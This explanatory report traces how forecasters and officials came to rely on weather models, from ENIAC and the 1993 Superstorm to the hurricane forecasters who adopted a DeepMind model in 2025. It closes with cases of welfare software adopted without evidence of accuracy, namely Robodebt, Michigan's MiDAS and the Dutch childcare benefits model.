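Small errors in a weather model's starting state grow as the model runs. Forecasting centres therefore run it many times from slightly different starting states, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs produce more than six inches of snow, the raw probability is 30%, which forecasters can adjust if past ensembles had too narrow a spread. In an example from Geelhart's *Numerical Weather Prediction*, the runs forecasting snowfall for Missoula, Montana, in January 2020 agreed closely for the first 36 hours and then spread widely,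 with many well above the main run. A forecaster who looked only at the main run would have missed the chance of much heavier snow.

Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to the Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, a modern one-week forecast is as accurate as a typical three-day forecast was in 1980. The European forecasting centre, which set out to predict the weather four to ten days ahead, reached the ten-day mark in February 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization's history *Weather and Climate Forecasting*.

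The usual measure behind such figures compares forecast and actual pressure patterns about five kilometres up. It describes the broad flow of the atmosphere, and says much less about how much rain will fall on one valley. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction for small-scale events at somewhere between hours and days, compared with one to two weeks for major weather events. (Some centres now also run machine-learned models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations.)

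### Early forecasts and forecasters' doubts

In 1922 the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather by hand. His six-hour forecast for two points took at least six weeks to calculate and was grossly wrong, and nobody tried again until the late 1940s.

In March 1950, five meteorologists went to an army laboratory in Maryland to use ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer. They worked for 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recreated all four and compared them with persistence, the assumption that the weather map will not change. As with risk scores, how accurate the forecasts were depended on the measure. Their typical error was clearly smaller than that of persistence in only one case, but three of the four were substantially better at predicting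 how sharply pressure varies from place to place, which matters more for the winds.

The Weather Bureau, as the Weather Service was then called, set up a joint forecasting unit with the military in 1954. The unit began issuing computer forecasts the next year. NOAA's *Our History*, an account by the Weather Service's parent agency, describes the results as "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". The unit switched to a simpler model, which produced useful forecasts from 1958. By 1960 some of the computer's products were better than those people drew by hand, according to Geelhart, but they mostly described conditions high in the atmosphere. Using them to predict weather on the ground was still difficult, and forecasters remained sceptical.

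Harper (2009), in *Will meteorologists lose their jobs?*, writes that forecasters resisted using the computer's charts because they lacked confidence in them and feared for their jobs. The fear of job loss was common enough that Joseph Smagorinsky, one of the ENIAC team, had to address it in a radio interview.

Forecasters came to depend on the models as the models improved, which fits the record view. But the incentive view could also explain this, because the Weather Bureau kept its forecasters and the threat to their jobs faded over the same years.

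### The storm of February 1979

Forecasters expected four to six inches of snow around Washington on the Presidents' Day weekend of 1979, according to Senesac's *Unpredictable*. The forecast seemed right by late Sunday evening, when a little under five inches had fallen, the snow had stopped and the Weather Service had taken down its advisories.

Overnight the storm strengthened explosively off the coast. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Surprise! The 1979 Presidents' Day mega-snowstorm that no one saw coming* (2019) recounts that by 4 a.m. forecasters had raised their prediction for Washington to two feet of snow, but the region was already at a standstill. The Weather Service had not planned for extra staff. It telephoned Chet Henricksen, the lead forecaster who lived closest, and he could barely drive through the snow to the office.

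Uccellini (2014), in *Reflecting on the Presidents Day Storm*, states that nobody forecast the heavy snow even six hours ahead. An official who trusted the forecast completely on Sunday night would have sent the snowplough crews home. Louis Uccellini, who later ran the Weather Service, blames the models of the time. They calculated the weather at points 127 or 190 kilometres apart, at only seven heights, and used no satellite data. Few instruments measured the ocean where the storm grew.

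Meteorologists could repair a model that made mistakes, while people in the experiments on algorithm aversion could only keep theirs or abandon it. The failed forecast led to years of research and an annual workshop on such storms, and Uccellini says the reaction to it produced the models in use today. When a similar storm approached in February 2003, forecasters predicted it three to five days ahead, and meteorologists at a conference changed their travel plans to get home in time.

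### The Superstorm of March 1993

The new models had their main public test between those two storms. In the second week of March 1993, Weather Service forecasters began warning of a major East Coast storm that weekend, before it had formed. They relied on computer models that predicted a storm would form over the Gulf of Mexico and move up the coast, and each new run gave much the same result.

The forecasters predicted the storm five days ahead and issued storm and blizzard warnings two days ahead, according to NOAA's *Forecasting the "Storm of the Century"*. They had never been able to do either for a storm of this size. They also used unusually strong language, calling the storm "of historic proportions".

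The governors of New York and the New England states acted on the forecast and declared emergencies before any snow had fallen. New York's turnpike authority announced that it would close the road on Friday night because forecasters expected three to four feet of snow in the mountains upstate. Uccellini, by then a lead forecaster, recalls in NOAA's *On This Day* that it was "remarkable to us" that people had started making decisions based on the forecast.

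The storm struck from 12 to 14 March. Syracuse, New York, received 43 inches of snow, and every major airport on the East Coast closed at some point. More than 270 people died across 13 states. NOAA believes the toll would have been significantly higher without the warnings. This is plausible, but NOAA was judging its own work, and nobody can count the deaths that early closures prevented.

Emergency officials in the northern states praised the forecasts for being accurate and for giving them time to prepare. They don't seem to have minded that winds there mostly reached only the lower end of the predicted range.

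In the South, people responded less consistently. March had been mild, and many radio and television stations did not dare to forecast much snow, according to the National Weather Service. In Florida, many residents worried more about frozen pipes and lost crops than about flooding, and so did some emergency managers whom forecasters had telephoned. They were used to severe coastal floods from hurricanes, not winter storms. The forecast was also worse there. The Weather Service had no suitable model for predicting how far such a storm would push the Gulf of Mexico inland, and it underestimated the flooding. The sea rose 12 feet in Taylor County, where at least seven people died.

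Neither officials nor forecasters had ever seen a correct five-day forecast of a storm as large as the one in 1993, so the case does not prove the record view. Northern officials must have relied on something broader, such as the Weather Service's reputation for everyday forecasts or their own experience of blizzards. They also had little to gain by waiting. A governor who ignores a warning of a historic storm may lose the next election, which is worse than the embarrassment that may follow from declaring an emergency too early.

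### What human forecasters still add

Officials in 1993 heard from human forecasters, not directly from the models. Whether those forecasters make the predictions more accurate is a question on which the Weather Service keeps unusually good records. The Weather Prediction Center, its national forecasting office, publishes comparisons of its staff's rainfall forecasts with the models' going back to 1993. It uses the threat score:

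threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose forecasters predict an inch of rain at 100 places. It falls at 60 of them, and also at 20 places they did not mark. The score is 60 / (60 + 20 + 40), or 0.5. The formula leaves out places that forecasters correctly expected to stay drier, because counting them would let forecasters score well just by working in a dry country.

Over about two decades, the center's forecasters beat the raw output of the two main American models by 20–40% when predicting an inch or more of rain for the next day, and the European centre's model by 5–15%. But raw output is easy to beat, because a model that is always two degrees too warm in one town needs only a simple correction. For decades the Weather Service has made such corrections with statistical formulas based on past errors. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather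 Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that averages of several corrected forecasts have done particularly well against people in forecasting contests.

Corrected ensembles do better still. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, by Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, cites research showing that they now notably outperform experienced human forecasters. This matches Meehl's findings about formulas and clinicians, although the research covered rainfall and temperature, and forecasters may still help most with unusual events. Forecasters also have to explain to a county what the forecast means for it, which these scores don't measure.

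### Between the model and the official

In 1993 the Weather Service communicated with emergency managers mostly through one-way printed messages. Managers with questions had to telephone, and some complained that they missed warnings because so much material arrived. The Weather Service has since built up what it calls impact-based decision support, in which local forecasters brief emergency managers, answer their questions and describe both the weather and its likely effects.

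The right advice depends on who needs it, so a single snowfall figure would not serve everyone preparing for a winter storm. *Weather for Emergency Management Decision Support* (Galluppi, Losego and Montz, 2012) gives three examples. A power company needs to know how much ice to expect 48 hours ahead, so that it can call in repair crews. A road manager who wants to spread brine the day before needs to know whether rain will come first. A school official may follow the forecast but still drive the roads in the morning before deciding whether to open.

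Forecasters who describe impacts also choose a cut-off for the official. Uccellini shows a scheme for Washington's Reagan National Airport that turned snowfall probabilities into warnings of slight, moderate or high impact. The warning was "high" if the chance of more than six inches in 24 hours exceeded 40%. If losses replace blame in the earlier formula, a 40% cut-off suits someone who loses 1.5 times as much from a missed storm as from a false alarm. A hospital that would lose far more from a missed storm should prepare at a much lower probability. The scheme works like the local tables that turn PSA scores into recommendations, and an official who departs from it may simply face different losses.

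A forecaster who knows the official can adjust for this in conversation. The National Academies' *Uncertainty in Decision Making* reports that clients of one large private forecasting company often ask what the forecaster would do in their situation. They want a judgment about their own decision from someone who understands the forecast's weaknesses, which a published accuracy score can't provide.

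After major disasters, the Weather Service also reviews its own performance. For NOAA's *Superstorm of March 1993* (1994), survey teams interviewed forecasters, emergency managers, journalists and members of the public about how accurate and timely the forecasts had been and what people had done in response. Allegheny County did something similar for its screening tool, but the Weather Service does it routinely. Reviews can also reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy scores, such as a correct warning that went out under the wrong heading.

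### How emergency managers use forecasts

Even with all this help, emergency managers often make poor use of forecasts. Galluppi and colleagues concluded in 2012 that managers typically did not know where to find the right information, struggled to understand it when they found it, and were unsure how to act on it.

Probabilities cause particular difficulty. The National Academies cite a survey in which most Weather Service customers wanted to know how uncertain a forecast was, but were much less interested in probabilities. Some road agencies sensibly preferred a plain yes-or-no forecast, because they would treat the roads at any chance of snow or ice.

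Wernstedt and colleagues tested 231 county emergency managers on invented scenarios. In one, a seasonal forecast warned of a destructive flood in a community of 1,000 homes. The researchers told one group that the flood could severely damage 1 out of every 10 homes, and another that there was a 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged. They then asked the managers to rate how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan, and 68% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a rating above the midpoint. A third group, told that the flood could damage 9 out of 10 homes, was hardly more willing to act than the first, at 69%.

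Wernstedt and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two groups to trouble with numbers, but a manager could reasonably respond differently to the two descriptions. "1 out of every 10 homes" suggests that about 100 families will lose their homes, while "a 0.1 probability" could mean a 90% chance that nothing happens. The similar answers for 1 in 10 and 9 in 10 are harder to defend, unless losing 100 homes was already enough to justify the plan.

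In another scenario, managers chose between a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the certain option as saving 25 homes out of 100, 65% chose it, but only 9% did when it was described as losing 75.

The survey also supports the incentive view. Wernstedt and colleagues asked some managers to imagine ignoring a forecast of a destructive flood that then happened, and 64% said they would worry about their jobs, compared with 18% of those asked to imagine spending heavily to prepare for a flood that never came. If blame works this way, we would expect managers to act even when the probability of a flood is fairly low, so their readiness to act is weak evidence that they trust the forecast.

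A false alarm did not seem to destroy trust either. Most managers said that preparing for a flood that never came would not change how they treated the next forecast, and only 18% said it would make them less willing to act. But 48% expected it to make a manager in another county less willing, which suggests that some gave flattering answers about themselves. Only 17% of the invited managers took part, and nobody in the survey faced a real flood.

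*Identifying the Information Preferences of Emergency Managers During Fire Weather Events*, by Jolley, Meister and colleagues, combined five interviews with an early 2025 survey of 292 managers. Five days before dangerous fire weather, the largest group (36%) most wanted to know how likely it was. An hour before, 53% most wanted to know about conditions such as wind and humidity. Managers do use probabilities, but mainly while they still have time to decide whether to prepare.

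One of the managers interviewed praised Windy, an app that shows the wind on a map, because it looked good and was easy to understand, but admitted "I can't say how accurate it is". The view that officials trust forecasts because of their record doesn't easily explain this, since the manager also had a well-scored public forecast available. Jolley and colleagues also cite studies in which wildfire managers used decision tools mostly to justify choices they had already made, much as some judges used risk scores.

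### Valencia and Kerr County

An early warning can achieve little when officials are slow to act on it, as the 2024 floods in Valencia showed. Spain's weather agency had been forecasting heavy rain for days, and the University of Valencia cancelled classes the evening before the floods. Shortly after 7:30 a.m. on 29 October, the agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of Valencia province. The regional government's emergency committee did not meet until 5 p.m. The government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., after water had swept through many towns. About 230 people died in the province.

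The judge leading the criminal inquiry has said the alert was late and its content mistaken, and has argued that officials had enough information to act sooner. The regional government blamed the national government's river authority. In its messages that afternoon, the authority had reported a falling flow in the Poyo ravine until 6:43 p.m., when it reported 1,686 cubic metres per second.

Both accounts may be partly right. Officials can't tell from a rain warning for a whole province which ravine will overflow, and some places got more rain than forecasters had predicted. But a red warning was a good reason to gather the committee in the morning and have someone watch the ravines. Around midday, the regional president, Carlos Mazón, said publicly that the storm was expected to weaken by about 6 p.m., so he was relying on some kind of forecast, though a more reassuring one than the red warning.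 The university acted on the public forecasts, so any distrust of the weather agency wasn't universal.

The Weather Service issued a flood watch for Kerr County, Texas, early in the afternoon of 3 July 2025, saying that up to seven inches of rain could fall in isolated places. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July it warned of life-threatening flash flooding, and at 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency. More than 100 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River.

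State legislators heard evidence about the timeline at a hearing in Kerrville on 31 July. William Thomas, the county's emergency management coordinator, testified that he had been ill and asleep until about 5:30 a.m. The county judge, its highest elected official, was asleep out of town. Nobody woke the sheriff until about 4:20 a.m. These officials had not seen the warning, so they can't have distrusted it.

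Trust may have mattered the day before, when the county had to decide whether a flood watch on a holiday weekend justified keeping someone on duty overnight. Flood watches are common in that part of Texas and most pass without disaster, so officials could have trusted the Weather Service and still treated this one as routine. Thomas also missed the state's planning calls that day. The local Weather Service office's warning coordination meteorologist, whose job included building relationships with emergency managers, had retired in April and had not been replaced. The office had extra forecasters on duty that night, and there is no clear evidence that filling the post would have changed what the county did.

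At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter in the county asked for a phone alert telling residents to move to higher ground, according to recorded radio traffic. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it.

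## How hurricane forecasters came to use machine-learned models

Weather forecasters consult computer models before they advise officials. In 2025, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, began using a Google DeepMind model whose forecasts they could not fully explain. Within five months they were citing it in public forecasts for one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record. Their experience helps test whether officials must understand a tool before they rely on it.

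### A model without equations

Like a physical model, a machine-learned weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere, but it contains no explicit equations of motion. Its developers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, on decades of past weather. They adjust the settings until the network, given the atmosphere at one moment, closely predicts what came next. If a certain pattern of pressure and wind has usually turned hurricanes north, the trained network will tend to predict a northward turn when the pattern recurs, although nobody wrote a rule for this.

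Once trained, a machine-learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on an ordinary laptop, while a physical model takes hours on a supercomputer, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10. But machine-learned models still depend on physical ones. Most learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. DeepMind's model also starts its forecasts from a snapshot of the weather produced by the European forecasting centre's physical system.

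Google's earlier weather models showed promise in predicting storms' tracks but predicted their intensity, or peak wind speed, poorly. Meares (2025) acknowledges on Google's website, in *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, that forecasters did not fully trust them. For the new model, the developers added a second set of data, covering nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones from the past 45 years (Human Progress, *This impressive AI model predicted Hurricane Melissa's perilous growth*). The model also introduces random disturbances as it runs to produce 50 possible outcomes for each storm, which forecasters could read much as they read an ensemble from a physics-based model.

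### From testing to Hurricane Melissa

Two DeepMind researchers showed the model to the Center's staff in March 2025. In June, Google launched a website with the model's live forecasts and its predictions for past storms. Google's staff also sat with forecasters to see how they worked. After one forecaster explained how much of the job concerned storms that had not yet formed, Google's staff added a display of those storms.

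Wallace Hogsett, the science and operations officer at the National Hurricane Center, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the Center and its partners tested the new models before using any of them in operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began using the models alongside their existing tools.

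DeepMind's model had an early success with Hurricane Erin in August, when it produced the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days ahead, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). The main American physical model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), performed poorly that year. Lowry writes in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) that forecasters, himself included, quickly noticed both trends and gave the GFS less weight.

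In October, the GFS kept predicting that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea, and its five-day forecasts missed by an average of 500 miles. DeepMind's model predicted that Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest category. The Center gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and its forecasters wrote that DeepMind's model had increased their confidence (Freedman, in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of about 185 miles per hour.

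Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better, but that the official intensity forecasts beat every model's up to four days ahead, so the forecasters were not simply copying the model.

### The 2025 results

During a storm, the Center issues a forecast every six hours, with positions and peak winds for up to five days ahead. After the season it compares these with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. It scores models on the same cases, using only versions that were available when forecasters had to write. It also measures skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

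skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms, so its errors give some idea of how hard a season was to forecast.

The table gives average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Track errors are in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 miles) and intensity errors are in knots. The corrected consensus is a weighted blend of models that adjusts for their past errors.

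| Forecast | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Intensity, 1 day | Intensity, 3 days | Intensity, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Corrected consensus | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| American hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
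| European physical model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| American GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

DeepMind's three-day track errors were 18% smaller than the official forecast's, giving it a skill of 77% against 72%. Its five-day track errors were 3% larger. In the eastern Pacific, where storms were easier to predict that year, DeepMind's five-day track errors were 22% smaller than the official forecast's, but its intensity errors were larger at every range.

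By these figures, the model beat the official intensity forecast at three of the eight ranges the Center scores in the Atlantic, and at none in the eastern Pacific. Some of the press coverage was more favorable. Lowry wrote that the model had beaten the official intensity forecast over most forecast periods.

The forecasters could see the model's earlier runs, so the comparison is also not between the model and people working without it. When the GFS does badly, the official forecast is usually worse too, but in 2025 the official track errors were below their five-year average while the GFS had its worst season in 20 years. Lowry thinks DeepMind's model probably made the difference, which is plausible, but forecasters could also use the European model and the consensus. Nobody recorded what they would have predicted without DeepMind's model, so their reliance on it can't be calculated the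 way a judge's could be in the Dane County trial.

### Good on tracks, useless on intensity

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the European physical model and a machine-learned one. In 2025 the machine-learned model had smaller track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific than the official forecast, but its intensity forecasts were no better than the baseline's.

Lowry blames its training data. The reanalysis is too coarse to show a hurricane's small, violent core, and training a model to minimise error tends to make its predicted storms weaker still. Suppose a hurricane will bring 100-knot winds to one of two towns and 20-knot winds to the other, and each town is equally likely to get the stronger winds. A model that picks one town will be right half the time and wrong by 80 knots in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 3,200. If it predicts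 60 knots for both, it is always wrong by 40 knots, and its average squared error is 1,600. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to predict 60 knots, which is below hurricane strength. DeepMind reduced the problem by training its model on the recorded peak winds of past storms.

Forecasters were used to tools that were good at only one task. As the table shows, the European physical model was useful for tracks in 2025 but had almost no skill on intensity. DeepMind's model was the best at predicting rapid strengthening two or three days ahead, but it struggled at shorter range. A single judgment about whether to trust "AI" would have missed these differences.

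In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut its model's intensity errors to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the model's single main forecast, so Lowry advised caution about the ensemble's intensity forecasts for the rest of the season (Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026)).

### Why the Center judges by seasons

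Hogsett played down the success with Melissa. He said the Center does not like to judge a new tool's overall value by one model's success or failure, because evaluating a model's skill and reliability takes a long time. Traditional models had done better in other cases.

The verification data support this caution. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the GFS's average Atlantic track errors for the season by roughly 20–30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead. It is also hard to tell whether a forecast of one storm was accurate because the forecast was good or because the storm was easy to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the baseline's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors for one-day forecasts, but only 23% for five-day forecasts. They consider the baseline a reasonable guide to difficulty over a season but probably a poorer one for a single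 storm.

Even a season is a small sample. The table's five-day track figures come from 59 forecasts, about 15 days' worth at one every six hours. Successive forecasts of the same storm also tend to share the same errors.

However, the forecasters relied on the model for Hurricane Melissa after four months of live results, before the season had ended and before the first full report appeared in March 2026. They could also look at its predictions for past storms and compare it with other models every six hours, which made it more reasonable to rely on the model so early.

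### The second season

The 2026 results are preliminary, and final figures will probably not appear before spring 2027, since the Center published its 2025 report in late March. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, according to figures that Local 10 attributes to James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and the corrected consensus was more accurate than both.

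Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The physical models had favoured a landfall farther west and at least a day later. DeepMind's model came closest to the actual location and, three days ahead, predicted the timing to within a few hours (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The analysis came from a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's intensity less accurately than the official forecast did, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

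As of mid-October, DeepMind's track forecasts for the season were still more accurate than the official ones. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026 (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so most of the new evidence about hurricanes comes from the Pacific.

### Reliance without full understanding

Forecasters were open about their discomfort with AI models. Franklin called the models "kind of a black box" and said that, without physics to constrain them, they could produce almost any answer. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters like to know why a model is right, and that in this case he did not know.

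The forecasters used the model anyway, and gave less weight to the GFS, whose equations they understood. Knowing those equations did not tell them why the GFS was failing, and at the end of the season Lowry wrote that the cause was still unclear. Their choice is good evidence for the record view's claim that results can be enough for trust. It also fits the interviews in which few intelligence professionals blamed opacity for the neglect of crowd forecasts.

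The forecasters did know what data the model had learned from and why earlier AI models had failed on intensity. According to the discretion view, users need this kind of knowledge to judge where a tool is likely to go wrong. The forecasters also kept comparing the model's output with that of other models, so by this report's definitions they relied on it but did not fully trust it. The case therefore can't show that users can do without understanding a tool when they have nothing else to check it against.

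The Center already had a scoring system, which made acceptance easier because it could compare a new model with familiar ones without first arguing about how to measure success. Its staff also had a reason to care about the scores, because a federal performance law requires the Center to have a yearly target for its average track error at 48 hours. In 2025 it narrowly missed that target, with an average error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52. The incentive view therefore also predicts that forecasters would adopt a more accurate model.

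The forecasters also kept the final say. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it. Hogsett's answer to whether AI would replace human forecasters was "a resounding 'no'", so they had less reason to fear being replaced than forecasters in the 1950s did.

Forecasters' decision to keep the final say may have made the official forecast less accurate. Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model over many storms, but DeepMind's model beat it on Atlantic tracks in 2025 at every range up to four days. Some of the gap may be deliberate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every few hours, while the Center prefers gradual changes because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation when the forecast keeps changing. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were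 much smaller overall, but its forecasts jumped around, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. This supports the discretion view's argument from goals, although nobody has calculated how much accuracy the Center gives up for consistency.

Finally, the Center kept its other tools when it added DeepMind's model, which limited the damage a bad forecast could do. An additional model can also improve the combined forecast without being the best one. If two models each typically miss by 100 miles and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically miss by about 71 miles. Hogsett said that learned and physical models are useful together because they make different types of errors.

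These conditions were all present at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But they applied equally to the European Centre's machine-learned model, and Lowry still warned against its intensity forecasts. The conditions can explain why forecasters were willing to try new models, but forecasters seem to have chosen which forecasts to use based on the models' results.

The people who evaluated the model in this case were professional forecasters, not elected officials. They could read error tables, had used dozens of other models, and did not have to order anyone to leave home. A governor preparing for a hurricane normally receives the Center's forecast and its explanation of the likely flooding and wind damage. Forecasters have already decided how much weight to give DeepMind's model, so the governor can rely on it without knowing it exists.

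## Government tools adopted without evidence of accuracy

The National Hurricane Center tested DeepMind's model before relying on it and could check the accuracy of its forecasts within days. Welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands relied for years on software with no comparable record of accuracy. In Australia, the agency's own early figures suggested that the method usually gave the wrong answer.

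### Australia's Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared the two sets of figures. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), recipients had to go online to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that income evenly across the period and calculated what they "should" have received.

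Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work to study and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her annual income is A$26,000, which the software averages to A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit. Although she owes nothing, the government demands A$5,200 plus a 10% penalty of A$520.

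Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes. Deanna Amato, who later challenged the scheme in court, had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit, according to an article on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. The article also cites an analysis for the Royal Commission, which found that at most 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments did.

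The Department of Human Services had evidence of the problem before it began running the scheme. Its 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but the department did not find out before going ahead. In mid-2015 it piloted the process on groups of 1,000 and 1,600 people. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed, which meant the department would decide most cases by averaging. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

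Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. After the online version started sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, newspapers ran many stories about people facing debts they did not owe. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers and then the head of her department. Tribunals cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using averaging on everyone else.

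In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded that its rules complied with the law, but officials had misled him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It found that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

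The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. Two recipients had gone to the Federal Court, which led the department to consult the Solicitor-General. He advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, puts the scheme's cost to the government at A$565.2 million.

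In the public argument about Robodebt's accuracy, both sides cited a figure that could not measure it. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called this a 20% error rate. But averaging created many of those debts, so the 80% would have included a person wrongly charged A$5,200. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 76% of the people who had gone through the online process.

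### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began checking unemployment claims in October 2013. It ruled on cases and automatically imposed large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021).

The system had a basic fault despite any testing the agency did before launch. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that data was not imported properly into the US$47 million system, which often accused people based on incomplete information. A trial on claims that staff had already investigated by hand would probably have exposed the problem.

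From late 2013 to mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Those cases may not have been typical, but the system wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, so at least 37% of all the accusations were false. Bridge Michigan gives a higher figure of 40,000 people with valid claims.

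The results of appeals should have alerted Michigan's unemployment agency to errors in its fraud findings. The state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time and the agency saw only some of its mistakes.

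MiDAS ran without active human oversight for almost two years, until August 2015. The auditor reported its findings in 2016, and the state agreed to extensive reforms in 2017. It kept the software for years afterwards, before hiring the consultancy Deloitte to replace it for US$78 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). According to the privacy association IAPP, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. The scores helped determine which parents a civil servant would check, but officials still made the decisions.

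Amnesty found that the authority had not assessed the model's risk to human rights or taken steps to prevent discrimination before using it (Dutch News, 2021). The model was in use by 2014. The authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality by that year, but in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people. The Dutch data protection regulator called this processing unlawful and discriminatory (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The authority stopped using the model after a report by the consultancy KPMG (DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*).

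Of the 1,000 applications with the highest scores, 82.3% came from households with incomes below €20,000. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement (NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022)). These figures show who was most affected by the checks, but not how well the model predicted mistakes. The authority would have had to check a random sample of families as well to measure that, and compare how many errors it found among them and among the high-scoring families.

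The model selected files for review, while officials decided whom to accuse of fraud and how much to reclaim. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded thousands of euros from them. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a family that could not document a small part of its childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld rulings against parents, and the head of the data protection authority condemned its record in Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

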